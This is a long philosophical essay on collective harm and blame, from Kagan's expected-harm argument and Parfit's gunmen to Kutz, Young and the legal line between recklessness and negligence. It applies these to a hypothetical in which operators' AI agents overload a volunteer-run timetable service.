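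Hedden, in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, replies that buffers space triggers further apart rather than removing them, so crossing one may have a larger effect. Shoppers also know very little about where the triggers are. Even industry experts could not say how many sales it would take to change the long-run number of animals farmed. Lower sales this year might leave the herd unchanged but persuade a rancher to switch to sheep later. Hedden adds that a purchase can be wrong even if its expected effect is less than one chicken. If a chicken's suffering is more than a hundred times as bad as the meal is good, an expected effect of a hundredth of a chicken is enough.

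Hedden grants in a footnote that ignorance wouldn't save Kagan's argument if suppliers deliberately kept their limits well away from demand. Hedden sees little sign of this in farming, but people who run websites routinely do it, as Wikimedia does by keeping spare capacity. Budolfson's objection is therefore stronger for outages than for chickens. An operator with good reason to think the timetable service has plenty of spare capacity could put the chance of being decisive far below 1 in 20,000.

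But few operators can be sure of this for long. In *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell points out that buffers reassure people only if total demand is stable or predictable. The number of AI agents is neither stable nor predictable, and automated traffic can use up the spare capacity, as crawlers did at Wikimedia.

Most agents on scaffold A have an even weaker defence. Their needless checks bring their operators so little benefit that a very small expected harm outweighs it.

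### Do some harms have no trigger?

Kagan's calculation needs a trigger, and he argues that every harm of this kind has one. Suppose someone asks the torturers' victim "Are you in pain?" at each setting of the dial. The victim answers no at zero and yes at a thousand, so the answer must change at some setting. Kagan concludes that this setting feels different from the one before it.

Julia Nefsky objected in 2011 that Kagan relied on an unsolved puzzle, the sorites paradox. Adding one grain of sand never seems to turn a few grains into a heap, yet enough grains make one. According to the summary of Nefsky's view in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice* (Venkatesh, 2023), philosophers have to confront this paradox and can't use it to show that cases like Harmless Torturers are impossible.

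Spiekermann agrees with Nefsky that a change in a victim's answer doesn't prove that the feeling has changed. A victim could say without contradiction that a setting feels just like the last one and that it now hurts. Hedden adds that the answers might be responses to something other than pain, such as damage to the body. Kagan anticipates part of this by allowing that a difference in pain might not show up when the victim compares two neighbouring settings with each other. It might appear only when the victim compares each of them with a third, or in how often the victim complains of discomfort, such as eleven times in a hundred rather than ten.

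Hedden offers a better argument for the same conclusion. "Exactly as painful as" works like "exactly as tall as". If Ann is exactly as tall as Bea, and Bea is exactly as tall as Cat, then Ann is exactly as tall as Cat. Likewise, if every setting were exactly as painful as the one before, the thousandth setting would be exactly as painful as setting zero, which is false. So at least one notch must change the pain, even if the victim can't tell which.

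Hedden argues that a difference can matter even if the victim can't detect it, because intense pain would be worse than mild pain even for an imagined animal that couldn't compare its pains. Gunnemyr (2024) also concludes in *Making a vague difference* that Nefsky found serious faults in Kagan's argument but didn't show that its conclusion is false. According to Gunnemyr, the best theories of vagueness all imply that there is a threshold in every such case.

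Nefsky's challenge also applies beyond pain. Suppose a committee must divide a large supply of water between two poor communities with equal claims to it. Giving one side a few more drops doesn't seem to make the division less fair, although giving it enough drops would. Hedden gives the same answer as before, since "exactly as fair as" is also transitive. In *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013), Chappell argues that philosophers misdescribe such cases, and that either many of the acts each make a very small difference or a few make a large one, with much the same expected harm either way.

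Chappell's *Five Fallacies of Collective Harm* (2021) lists five mistakes behind the belief that people can do harm together without any of them making a difference. An operator could make all five. The first is to treat a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing an outage as no chance. The second is to say that the servers respond only to large changes in traffic, even though enough small changes add up to a large one. The third is to infer that the 50,000th agent does no harm because the first did none. The fourth is to think that the load itself must be vague because the word "overloaded" is. The fifth is to conclude that the servers have no limit because the limit depends on luck. The limit may vary from hour to hour with the other traffic, but at any given moment some number of agents would be too many.

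These are good answers to careless versions of the excuse, but they don't refute Budolfson's objection that the chance of being decisive, even if it is above zero, can be too small to outweigh the benefit.

### Infinite cases and outcomes that are hard to rank

Hedden defends Kagan's conclusion for most real cases but describes two kinds of case where the argument fails. In one, infinitely many people each have a switch. If only finitely many flip their switches, everyone goes to heaven, but if infinitely many do, everyone goes to hell. No single flip can turn a finite number into an infinite one, so each person's expected harm is zero. This limits the theory but doesn't affect its application to a finite group such as 50,000 operators.

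The other kind is more realistic. Two outcomes are "on a par" when neither is better and they aren't exactly equal. A career in philosophy and one in journalism may be on a par, since an extra $100 in salary wouldn't settle the choice. Hedden imagines torturers flipping switches, where each flip makes the pain slightly more intense but also changes its type, from throbbing to burning or back. If there is no exact way to compare the two types, no flip makes things worse than they were just before it, yet together the flips take the victim from almost no pain to agony.

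Security reports to curl may have this structure. Each accurate report takes up a volunteer's evening and makes the software a little safer, and there may be no exact way to weigh the lost time against the added safety. The maintainers could end up exhausted even though no single report made things worse overall.

Hedden's solution uses a decision theory called Prospectism. It permits an act only if we can fill in the missing rankings, by consistently assigning numbers to the outcomes, so that no alternative has a higher expected value. Suppose 1,000 people have switches and one of them has no idea how many of the other 999 will flip. If she flips, every total from 1 to 1,000 is equally likely, and if she doesn't, every total from 0 to 999 is equally likely. The totals from 1 to 999 have the same probability either way, so they cancel out. The only difference is that flipping brings a 1 in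 1,000 chance that everyone flips, while not flipping brings a 1 in 1,000 chance that nobody does. Nobody flipping is better however we fill in the rankings, so Prospectism forbids her to flip.

The philosopher Miriam Schoenfield defends a rival to prospectism that permits the flip, because the person can be certain that it won't make the outcome worse. Hedden's result also weakens as people learn more about what others will do.

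### Gradual harms and triggering cases

The excuse that one share is too small to notice fails for a gradual harm measured in money, and we can show this without a theory of triggers. Each agent's 4 cents is a real cost, even if the volunteers have to buy capacity in blocks. Suppose each block serves 1,000 agents and costs $40 a day. One more agent probably adds nothing to the bill, but it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of adding $40, which is an expected cost of 4 cents. For gradual harms that people feel, such as pain or a slow website, the conclusion is less secure because it depends on either Hedden's argument that some step makes things worse or Spiekermann's argument that people must consider their acts in combination.

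Even so, an act that does 4 cents of real harm isn't wrong if it does more good than that. Nefsky makes this point with a version of Harmless Torturers that has one victim. If each torturer gets a pleasant back massage for turning the dial, the massage seems to outweigh a barely perceptible fraction of pain, so each torturer acts acceptably on the expected-harm approach. Chappell replies that the answer depends on how long the pain lasts and on whether benefits to the worst off count for more. If the massages really do outweigh the pain in total, the problem is whether to trade one person's agony for many small pleasures, and no longer concerns acts that make no difference.

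The timetable example raises the same difficulty. If each operator gains 10 cents a day, the agents produce $5,000 of benefit for $2,000 of cost, and would do nothing wrong if only the totals mattered. But the operators get all the benefit while the volunteers bear all the cost, and we can't tell whether that is fair by calculating expected harm.

Nefsky raises a related problem in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*. Ms. Lavish drives her SUV for fun most Sundays and often flies on holiday. Ms. Green rarely drives, except for an occasional trip to the woods to hike. If one of Green's trips produces the same emissions and the same pleasure as one of Lavish's, then under the expected-harm approach the two trips are morally alike. Either both are wrong, which seems too strict on Green, or both are fine, which seems too easy on Lavish. The approach also treats someone's only agent the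 same as one of another operator's five hundred, if each does the same harm and brings the same benefit.

In triggering cases, the excuse fails for operators who don't know where the limit is, unless their agents are useful enough to justify the risk. It succeeds for an operator who knows that one agent cannot be decisive. Venkatesh adds cases of pre-emption, where someone else would otherwise do the same thing. In Bernard Williams's example, George knows that if he turns down a job developing chemical weapons, another scientist will take it and do equivalent work. The expected difference is zero, even though the work does great harm. An operator could be in George's position if the timetable service admitted a fixed number of agents and queued the rest, because another agent would take any place that came free. Chappell accepts this sort of result in *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020),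 on the grounds that if other people are certain to cause the harm regardless, the fault is theirs.

If 40,000 agents are enough to cause the outage, no single operator can prevent it by withdrawing. The developer of scaffold A can't use that excuse, because removing scaffold A's 30,000 agents would leave only 20,000 running. If the developer can stop those agents, or reduce their checks enough, that one decision would prevent the whole $1,000,000 loss.

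## Can each person share the blame for what all do together?

When 40,000 agents are enough to cause the $1,000,000 outage and 50,000 are running, the operators cause the harm only together. Some philosophers think a person can be at fault for a harm like this even if it would have happened without their contribution, but they disagree about what the fault consists of.

### The two gunmen

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagines two snipers who each fire a fatal shot at the same person. Given that the other sniper fires, neither shot makes the victim worse off. If only the effects of single acts matter, neither sniper acts wrongly, which Parfit thinks is absurd. He proposes a principle, labelled C7, that an act that harms nobody by itself can still be wrong if it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm.

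To apply C7, we need a way to tell whose acts belong to the set. The victim would have lived if the two gunmen and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, yet Astaire had nothing to do with the killing. Parfit therefore counted only the smallest group whose members would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently, which leaves Astaire out.

This test fails for the outage because there is no one smallest group. At least 10,001 operators would have had to stay away to leave fewer than 40,000 agents running, and any 10,001 of them would have been enough. Parfit saw the same difficulty in a rescue where five people stand on a platform that needs the weight of only four.

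Petersson (2004), in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, argues that belonging to a set isn't what makes each shot wrong. We include the gunmen in the set and leave out Astaire because the gunmen's shots helped cause the death. An act can help cause a death even if the death would have happened without it.

Torpman (2024) gives a more exact test of causing in *Responsibility-Based Reasons to Act in Collective Impact Cases*. A person contributes to an outcome if their act belongs to a group of acts that was just enough to produce it. If five people act and any four would have been enough, each of the five belongs to four such groups. By this test, all 50,000 operators contributed to the outage, because each belongs to many groups of exactly 40,000.

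Torpman still requires the usual other conditions for blame, including foresight, so an operator who contributed to an outage but could not have foreseen it is not to blame for it.

### Why Parfit changed his mind

In the 1988 draft of *What We Together Do*, Parfit decided that C7 had been a mistake and separated two senses of "wrong". Suppose ten miners are together in one of two flooding shafts, and the rescuer can't tell which. Closing the first gate saves all ten if they are in shaft A and none if they are in shaft B. Closing the second does the reverse, and closing the third saves nine either way. The rescuer should close the third gate, although somebody who knew where the miners were would close the first or second. Closing the third gate is objectively wrong, given all the facts, but subjectively right, given what the rescuer had reason to believe. Parfit held that blame depends on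 what a person had reason to believe.

The two gunmen together acted wrongly in the objective sense, because the victim would have lived if neither had fired. Neither acted wrongly in this sense on his own, because the victim would have died without his shot. But each can still deserve blame. If each fired without knowing about the other, each had good reason to think he was killing someone, and deserves as much blame as a successful murderer. If they agreed beforehand, each did wrong in agreeing, because that made the other more likely to fire. If there was no agreement but each was certain that the other would fire, the blame depends on their motives. Parfit thought that only individuals can deserve blame, so the group deserves none in any of these cases.

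Parfit doubted that anyone deserves anything, but he thought that if people did, what they deserved could not depend on luck. An operator whose wasteful agent happens to visit a sturdy website would then be as much to blame as one whose agent visits a website that crashes.

Parfit had come to think that any appeal to groups relies on the effects of individual acts, because without those effects nobody can say who belongs to the group or how much each member's part matters. He also doubted that it matters whether other people are involved. In one example, a torturer invites his nephew to press the button on half-primed machines and tells him that lightning primed them. The victims' pain is the same whether lightning or other torturers primed the machines, and Parfit thought that pressing the button was equally wrong in both cases.

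For overdetermined pollution, Parfit's answer depends on what a person would lose by holding back. Someone who would lose nothing should hold back if there is the slightest chance that enough others will too, because it can't make things worse and might make them better. But if someone would lose something and enough others are certain to carry on, holding back is a pointless sacrifice. Most operators on scaffold A could cut their agents' needless checks and lose almost nothing. Any of them who have reason to suspect that the service is under strain therefore do wrong by leaving the setting alone, though an operator whose checks are all useful may not be doing wrong.

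Spreading a harm across many victims doesn't reduce it. An agent that costs 50,000 websites 4 cents each does as much damage as one that costs a single website $2,000. When a scattered harm seems too slight to worry about, Parfit recommends imagining the concentrated version. But he allows that blame may differ even when two acts are equally bad. A soldier who kills civilians with a bayonet shows a worse character than a bomber who knowingly kills them from above the clouds, and may deserve more blame.

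### Joining a shared project

In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz argues that people are accountable for what a group does if they intentionally do their part in its joint project, regardless of how much difference they made. One of his examples is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945. So many aircraft took part that one crew's bombs hardly affected the firestorm, but the airmen meant to do their part in the raid. *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (Nefsky, 2023) counts such a person among those who can say "We did it".

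This works well for organised groups. If a few hundred operators agreed to flood the timetable service and shut it down, each would be complicit in the outage, even those whose agents were not needed. The staff of a company that knowingly ships a harmful default also share a project.

Kutz's view fits the 50,000 operators badly, because they don't know one another and each only wants to find out when a bus leaves. Using the same service at the same time is no more a joint project than sheltering from the rain under the same bridge. For harms like air pollution, where people share no project, Kutz relies partly on what their conduct expresses, such as a lack of concern for the victims.

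Nefsky thinks that an intention to take part isn't enough even when people share a goal. In Drops of Water, someone may ask why they should give up their pint if it won't relieve anyone's thirst. Saying that they would be doing their part doesn't answer the question, because a useless pint doesn't seem to be part of the rescue. And if doing one's part only means showing solidarity, they could keep the water and hold up a banner instead.

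In 2020, Wieland and van Oeveren proposed dropping the intention. In their view, anyone who adds to the quantity that does the damage, such as the load on a server, participates in the harm. That would include all 50,000 operators. Nefsky replies with a case where Dr. Evil opens canal locks to drown Austin Powers, and a bystander gets into the water to rescue him. The rescuer's body raises the water level by an amount too small to matter, but on this view the rescuer has participated in the drowning. Similarly, a volunteer who opens the timetable page to see why it is slow would count among those who crashed it.

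### Helping without being decisive

Nefsky thinks an act can make progress towards an outcome without deciding it. Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, describes a voter who knows her vote almost certainly won't decide an election but still thinks of it as a real step towards the result she wants.

In *What Is the Point of Helping?*, Fanciullo argues that an act can help to bring about an outcome if it could be part of the cause and if, at the time, the outcome might still fail to happen at least partly because too few people act in that way. If a parking meter already shows enough time to last until parking becomes free, a driver who adds coins isn't helping to avoid a ticket, because there was no chance of getting one for lack of coins.

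The same conditions can apply to harms. While the number of agents is climbing and nobody knows whether it will reach the limit, every new agent brings an outage closer. All the operators then have a reason to run their agents less. But having a reason against an act doesn't make someone blameworthy for doing it, since an operator may not know about the strain or may have better reasons to run the agent. The reason also weakens as the contribution shrinks or the outcome gets closer to settled, so it may not outweigh even a modest benefit. Budolfson raised the same difficulty for expected harm.

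Some people object that it can be wrong to contribute even when the outcome is already settled. If climate catastrophe were certain whatever anyone did, driving a gas-guzzling car could no longer help to cause it in Nefsky's sense, but some people would still think it wrong. In reply, Nefsky distinguishes the question of why people should avoid contributing to a harm they could still prevent together from the question of why they should avoid associating themselves with an inevitable harm. She claims only that her account is a necessary part of the answer to the first. An operator who starts an agent once an outage is certain therefore doesn't help to cause it, but may be at fault for some other reason.

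Fanciullo raises a different difficulty by replacing the other donors in Drops of Water with one machine that will release either 9,999 pints or none. Adding a pint now looks pointless, yet the conditions for helping still seem to hold. Nefsky could answer that only people's acts count. But suppose there are instead 9,999 machines, each just as likely as a person to release a pint. It is hard to see why a pint would help alongside people but not alongside machines that behave the same way. This matters for the timetable service, where programs make all the checks, although a defender of Nefsky could reply that people set those programs to work.

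### Can an unorganised crowd be to blame?

Instead of looking for a fault in each operator, we could ask whether the operators are at fault as a group. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* sets out four arrangements that Feinberg distinguished:

- A group may be liable although some of its members did nothing wrong.
- It may be liable because every member was at fault, whether or not each fault contributed to the harm. For example, all the campers in a wood may leave their fires smouldering, but only one fire spreads.
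- It may be liable because every member's fault contributed.
- The group may be at fault although no individual member is.

Feinberg illustrated the last arrangement with Jesse James, armed and alone, robbing a carriage full of train passengers. The passengers could have overpowered him by rushing him together, but nobody had a duty to go first and risk being shot. The 30,000 operators on scaffold A fit the third arrangement if leaving a wasteful default unchecked is a fault. The full 50,000 are more like the train passengers, except that the operators cannot see one another.

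In 1970 the philosopher Virginia Held argued that what she called a random collection of individuals can be morally responsible for failing to act as a group. An example is strangers in a subway car who watch one person attack another and do nothing. The right action has to be "obvious to the reasonable person", a phrase that CounterPunch's *Collective Responsibility and Our Moral Compass* (2021) quotes. If it isn't obvious, the strangers may still be responsible for failing to organise themselves to decide what to do.

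According to Held, if the collection is responsible, every member is too, though perhaps in very different proportions. Schmid (2016), in *Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections*, objects that one passenger might call the police, beg the others to help and get no response. The passengers would still have failed as a group, but this member of it would have done nothing wrong. Schmid concludes that the failure belongs to the whole group, while the personal blame falls on those who refused to join in.

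Petersson (2007), in *Collective Omissions and Responsibility*, considers what members of a group must have had in mind to be jointly to blame. Suppose an injured man lies under a girder that two people could lift but one could not. If the only two people who know about him can't communicate, neither is to blame for his death. If one of them refuses to consider what they could do together, that person is to blame. If they do consider it and fail, for example because they argue over whether to lift on "three" or on "ten" until the man dies, they may be to blame as a pair. Petersson therefore thinks a country's whole population can rarely be to blame for failing to overthrow a dictator, since some people may not know that revolt is possible and others may have no way to start one.

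The operators are like the two people who can't communicate, and most of them don't know that the service needs help, so they are not to blame as a group for failing to organise. That could change if the volunteers emailed every operator to ask for fewer checks and set up a forum to arrange it. Operators who read the message and ignored it would then be at fault, but an operator who argued for fewer checks and persuaded nobody would not be.

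Christian List and Philip Pettit set a stricter standard in *Group Agency* (2011). For them, a group is an agent in its own right only if it can form judgments and aims and act on them, which requires a way to make decisions. To be responsible, it must also face a morally significant choice, be able to judge the options and control which one it takes.

A group needs a decision procedure because its members' opinions don't always settle what the group thinks. Suppose three directors of a software firm agree that they should slow their agents down if the checks burden the timetable service and slower checks would serve customers just as well.

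| | Are the checks a burden? | Would slower checks do? | Slow the agents down? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First director | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second director | Yes | No | No |
| Third director | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The directors will slow the agents down if they vote on the two reasons, but not if they vote directly on the conclusion. Nobody can tell what the firm has decided without knowing how it decides. The 50,000 operators have no procedure at all, so they decided nothing as a group. Schwenkenbecher (2014), in *The limits of joint duties*, adds that an unstructured group has no identity independent of its members, although the members of some such groups may still be able to act together.

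If a firm develops scaffold A, the firm probably meets List and Pettit's standard. It can then be to blame for a harmful default even if its engineers, managers and testers each have a reasonable excuse.

### A shared duty to change the process

The political theorist Iris Marion Young thought that blame is often the wrong response to harms that many people produce through ordinary behaviour. *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2006) discusses sweatshop clothing. Shoppers look for bargains, shops press suppliers for lower prices, and factories cut costs to keep their contracts. Blaming one of these parties can suggest that the others are innocent, and people who feel accused tend to defend themselves instead of helping. Under Young's alternative, the social connection model, everyone whose actions contribute to the process shares a duty to work with others to change it, even if they have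 done nothing wrong.

Some people have to do more than others, and Young named four considerations for deciding how much: power over the process, privilege (how much someone gains from it), interest in changing it, and collective ability, meaning access to a group that can already act together. In the timetable example, the developer of scaffold A has the most power, because one change to a default reaches 30,000 agents. Each operator has little power but benefits from the service, and operators who belong to an active user forum also have some collective ability. The volunteers have the strongest interest in a change. Young accepted that victims can share the duty because of this interest, which seems hard on people who are already working for free.

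If 50,000 people share a duty, each can give the same excuse for neglecting it as for the harm itself, because one operator's efforts may well change nothing. Hindriks, in *The Problem of Insignificant Hands*, argues that people have to contribute only if the prospect of success is good enough and they can raise its probability by an appropriate amount. Asking the developer of scaffold A to change the default could well meet both conditions, but trying to persuade 10,001 strangers to switch off their agents probably would not.

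In her foreword to Young's *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), Martha Nussbaum objected that the model lets people off too easily. If someone has a duty to help change a process and does nothing, they eventually fail in that duty, and it is hard to see why they shouldn't be blamed for it. Young had partly answered this by holding that identifiable wrongdoers, such as factory owners who abuse their workers, deserve blame in the ordinary way, and by allowing people to criticise others for doing too little.

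Nussbaum's objection is convincing in the timetable example. In Young's model, none of the 50,000 operators deserves blame just for running an agent. But suppose an operator learns in March that the default setting is straining the service, and by June has neither changed it nor asked the developer to. That operator deserves blame for neglecting a duty that would have taken a few minutes, though not for the whole $1,000,000 outage.

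## When is indifference to harm reckless?

An operator who ignores a known strain on the timetable service deserves more blame than one who never heard of it. Criminal law similarly distinguishes recklessness from negligence, mainly by whether the person was aware of the risk. Nearly every operator in the timetable example is indifferent to the volunteers, but far fewer are reckless.

### Between knowledge and negligence

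The *Model Penal Code*, a template for criminal law that many US states have adapted, defines four kinds of fault. The table applies them to the $1,000,000 outage.

| Kind of fault | State of mind about the harm | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Wants to cause it | Someone launches agents in order to crash the service |
| Knowledge | Is aware that it is practically certain | Someone wants a bus time and knows that one more agent will crash the service |
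| Recklessness | Consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it | Someone reads a warning that the service is close to failing and keeps making needless checks |
| Negligence | Should be aware of such a risk but isn't | Someone never looks at how often the agent checks, when a reasonable person would have |

*Punishment and Blame for Culpable Indifference* (Simons, 2014) gives much the same list as the common order of decreasing culpability. The difference between recklessness and negligence often decides whether someone has committed a crime. Under the *Model Penal Code*, if an offence doesn't specify a kind of fault, recklessness is enough for a conviction but negligence is not. *Awareness and the Recklessness/Negligence Distinction* (Greenberg, 2023) describes a similar presumption in English law.

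Recklessness is a crime only when the law also forbids the harm, so an operator who costs the volunteers 4 cents may not have broken any criminal law. The definition of recklessness is still a useful test of how much blame somebody deserves.

The ranking works only for comparing attitudes to the same harm. An operator who is certain that an agent costs the service 4 cents a day causes that cost knowingly, but this is obviously less bad than recklessly risking a stranger's life.

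### Awareness of the risk

English law used to count some people as reckless even though they hadn't noticed the risk. The rule came from the case of Caldwell, who set fire to a hotel while drunk and said it hadn't occurred to him that anyone inside might be in danger. Seneviratne explains in *Carry on Caldwell* that a person was reckless if they created an obvious risk and either gave it no thought or recognised it and went ahead. The risk only had to be obvious to an ordinary, prudent adult, so a 14-year-old girl who burned down a shed was reckless, although she wouldn't have understood the danger even if she had thought about it.

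The House of Lords, then the highest court in the UK, abandoned the rule in *R v G* (2003). Two boys aged 11 and 12 set fire to some newspapers behind a shop, threw them under a bin and left. They thought the papers would burn out on the concrete, but the fire spread and did about £1 million of damage. The trial judge told the jury to make no allowance for the boys' age, and the jury convicted them.

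The Lords quashed the convictions and overruled Caldwell, according to e-lawresources' summary *R v G & R*. Lord Bingham wrote that someone who genuinely doesn't see a risk "may fairly be accused of stupidity or lack of imagination" but should not be convicted of a serious crime. The legal philosopher Antony Duff quotes this remark in *Two Models of Criminal Fault* (2019). Under the test the Lords adopted, a defendant is reckless only if they were aware of a risk of the harm and it was unreasonable to take that risk in the circumstances they knew about.

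People can be aware of something without thinking about it at that moment. Greenberg gives the example of a driver who changes down a gear because she is approaching a roundabout, without telling herself that she needs to. Similarly, a developer who read last week that scaffold A was overloading the timetable service is still aware of it this week, even while working on something else.

A person can be reckless without foreseeing exactly what will happen. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) sets out an argument that neither the developer nor the user can be responsible for an AI agent's crimes because neither can predict what the agent will do. Krook still proposes holding users responsible through intent, recklessness or strict liability. Recklessness is a partial answer to the argument, because an operator can know that an agent might overload websites without knowing which ones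 or when.

### How much risk is too much?

Under the *Model Penal Code*, the risk must be "substantial". The English test does not require this, and Duff points out in *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability* (1990) that taking even a small risk of minor injury can be reckless if nothing justifies it. Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan argue that "substantial" adds nothing to "unjustifiable". Duff replies in *Two Models of Criminal Fault* that some unjustified risks are too trivial to be worth criminalising. The 4 cents a day is a good candidate, because needless checks have almost no justification but prosecuting someone over them would be absurd.

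In the outage case, each agent adds a 1 in 20,000 chance of failure, while all 50,000 together make an outage as likely as not. An operator could therefore say that their own part of the risk was not substantial. The strength of that excuse may depend on the law's wording. New York's jury instruction on reckless homicide, reprinted by Law of Self Defense in *NY CJI2d 125.15 Manslaughter in the Second Degree*, covers conduct that "creates or contributes to" a substantial and unjustifiable risk of death. If a law on property damage used the same words, an operator who knew about the overall danger would have a weaker excuse. The developer of scaffold A has no such excuse with or without those words, because their agents make the difference between an outage and none.

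Whether a risk is justified depends on how likely and serious the harm is, and on what good the activity does. Surgeons may perform very dangerous operations if the patient has no better chance of survival. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206* quotes the reporter for the Model Penal Code, who uses surgery to show that someone with a proper purpose can create a substantial risk without being reckless. But the risk must actually be reasonable. Duff explains that a defendant who saw the danger and sincerely thought it worth taking is still reckless if reasonable people would disagree.

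The *Model Penal Code* also requires a "gross deviation" from how a law-abiding person would behave in the same situation. Most people leave most software on its default settings, so an operator who does so after reading one complaint on a forum probably hasn't deviated grossly. It would be much easier to convict a developer who receives the volunteers' server logs, could fix the problem in an afternoon, and refuses because frequent checks make the product seem more responsive.

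### Can someone be reckless without noticing the risk?

*R v G* didn't end the philosophical dispute about whether recklessness requires awareness of the danger. Duff describes two explanations of why it is so bad to cause harm knowingly. One is that the person chose the harm, since they knew it was up to them whether it happened. The other is that their willingness to cause it showed they didn't care about the victim. Recklessness requires awareness on the first explanation, but on the second, somebody could be reckless because they cared so little that the danger never occurred to them.

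The Lords took the second view in *Sheppard*, a 1980 case about wilful neglect of a child. They held that a parent who failed to get medical help could be guilty even if unaware of any risk to the child's health, as long as the parent was unaware because they didn't care whether there was one.

Duff argued in 1990 that recklessness is "practical indifference" to a risk or to the interests it threatens. In 2019 he described the reckless person as someone who accepts the risk as worth taking. He thought people could be reckless without noticing the risk. For example, a man may attack someone so violently that death is an obvious possibility, yet never think about death. Duff argued that this failure to notice can show the same fault as knowingly taking the risk.

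Greenberg objects that nobody can accept a risk they are unaware of, because accepting a risk is a way of responding to it. The attacker's failure to notice may show that he cares too little about other people's lives in general, but it doesn't show that he accepted this particular risk. Greenberg also doubts the earlier version of Duff's theory. If a life is at stake and a person can pay attention, not doing so seems as serious as being indifferent.

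Greenberg thinks awareness matters because it gives people an extra chance to stop. Suppose a man shows off a martial arts kick close to a shop window, knowing he might break it. His neighbour cuts down a tree without noticing that it will fall on somebody's window. The neighbour could have looked more carefully, and is at fault for not doing so. But the man had already recognised the danger and only had to refrain from kicking.

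Even on Duff's theory, few operators would be reckless. The attacker in his example can hardly separate the violence from the danger to life, but asking an agent when the next bus leaves is only loosely connected to crashing a server. An operator who told an agent to keep requesting pages no matter how often the service blocked it would be more like the attacker.

Caring about the victims is not a defence either. Duff notes that under the standard definition, a reckless person may regret taking the risk and hope no harm follows. Greenberg's example is a building foreman who reluctantly continues with unsafe practices to finish a job on time. A model provider that sincerely cares about safety could likewise be reckless if it released a model under commercial pressure, knowing the risk was unjustified.

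Attitudes are also hard to prove. The German criminal law category *dolus eventualis* requires awareness of a possible harm and, on many accounts, some acceptance of it. In a 1988 case about a man who knew he had HIV and had unprotected sex without warning his partners, a German court allowed evidence of his character and past life to show his attitude. Duff reports the worry that courts may end up punishing character itself.

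### Wilful blindness

Some people suspect the truth and avoid confirming it. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless they actually believe that it doesn't. A courier who is fairly sure that a suitcase contains drugs therefore counts as knowing that it does, even if they refuse to open it.

In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a civil patent case, the US Supreme Court held that wilful blindness also requires deliberate steps to avoid learning the fact. A company had copied a rival's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer to check whether its product infringed any patents, without mentioning the copying. The Court found this to be wilful blindness.

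By this standard, a developer is wilfully blind if they suspect that the default setting is crippling websites and then shut down the address for complaints. An operator who never wondered how often the agent checks is not wilfully blind, because they had no suspicion to avoid confirming.

The doctrine matters most when an offence requires knowledge. Prosecutors seldom need it to prove recklessness, since a person who avoids looking because they suspect danger is usually already aware of a risk. The Code's rule also concerns facts that already exist, such as the contents of a suitcase. To cause a future harm knowingly, a person must be aware that the harm is practically certain.

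### When a large activity is nearly certain to hurt somebody

At large scale, some harm is often practically certain. Suppose an AI model runs 10 million tasks a day, and each has an independent one in a million chance of harming a third party. The model provider can expect an average of 10 harms a day, and only about one day in 22,000 would pass without any. An operator who runs 10 of these tasks a day has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing any harm that day.

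| | Model provider | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks a day | 10 million | 10 |
| Expected harms a day | 10 | 0.00001 |
| Chance of any harm that day | 99.995% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Average time between harms | 2.4 hours | 274 years |

So, on the same facts, the provider can be aware of a substantial risk while the operator's risk is negligible. A million such operators together produce the provider's 10 harms a day.

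Does the provider knowingly injure 10 people a day? In *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012), Kenneth Simons distinguishes knowing that an act will almost certainly injure a particular person from knowing that a large activity will almost certainly injure somebody. A company that starts a big construction project may be nearly sure some worker will get hurt, even with good precautions. Simons thinks going ahead is ordinarily much less culpable than doing something nearly certain to injure one identified worker, and is often not culpable at all. If running a risk once is not seriously wrong, exposing more people to the same risk usually doesn't make it seriously wrong.

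American civil law reflects a similar distinction. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of that law, recommends treating a near-certain harm as intentional only if the defendant knows it will happen to a particular victim or to someone in a small, localised group.

Any company that sells millions of cars can also predict that some people will die in them, and builders can make similar predictions about large projects. If statistical knowledge were enough for serious blame, hardly any large industry could operate innocently. A provider could also become less culpable by splitting into a thousand small companies, even though the same number of people would get hurt.

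Whether the provider is reckless therefore depends mostly on whether the risk is justified. Suppose each harm costs the victim $10,000. The provider's tasks then do $100,000 of expected harm a day, or 1 cent a task. If each task is worth 50 cents to the person who requests it, the benefits exceed the harm at any scale, because both grow in proportion to the number of tasks. This gives the provider a serious defence, although, as in the timetable example, comparing totals isn't enough to decide whether this is fair.

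The defence is much weaker if the provider can prevent the harm cheaply. Suppose a filter costing $20,000 a day would stop nine of the 10 daily harms, saving third parties $90,000. A provider that knows this and leaves the filter out can't easily justify the risk. The operator's 10 tasks do only 10 cents of expected harm a day, so it would have no good reason to pay for the filter alone. Large scale can therefore make a precaution worthwhile, and failing to take it reckless, even though each task is no more dangerous.

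The Ford Pinto case shows how a court might come to consider whether indifference to harm is reckless. In 1978, three teenagers died when another vehicle hit their Pinto from behind, and Indiana prosecuted Ford for reckless homicide. The law took effect after Ford had built the car, so the trial concerned whether the company had recklessly failed to warn owners or recall the cars. The jury acquitted Ford in 1980.

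### Evidence that someone knew

Defendants rarely admit they knew of a risk, so prosecutors look for evidence such as incident reports, test results and complaints. If the danger was obvious, that is also some evidence that the defendant knew of it, since people usually notice obvious dangers. In one English case, a man named Parker slammed down the handset of a phone that didn't work, and said it hadn't occurred to him that he might break it. The court upheld his conviction, reasoning that he must have closed his mind to the risk.

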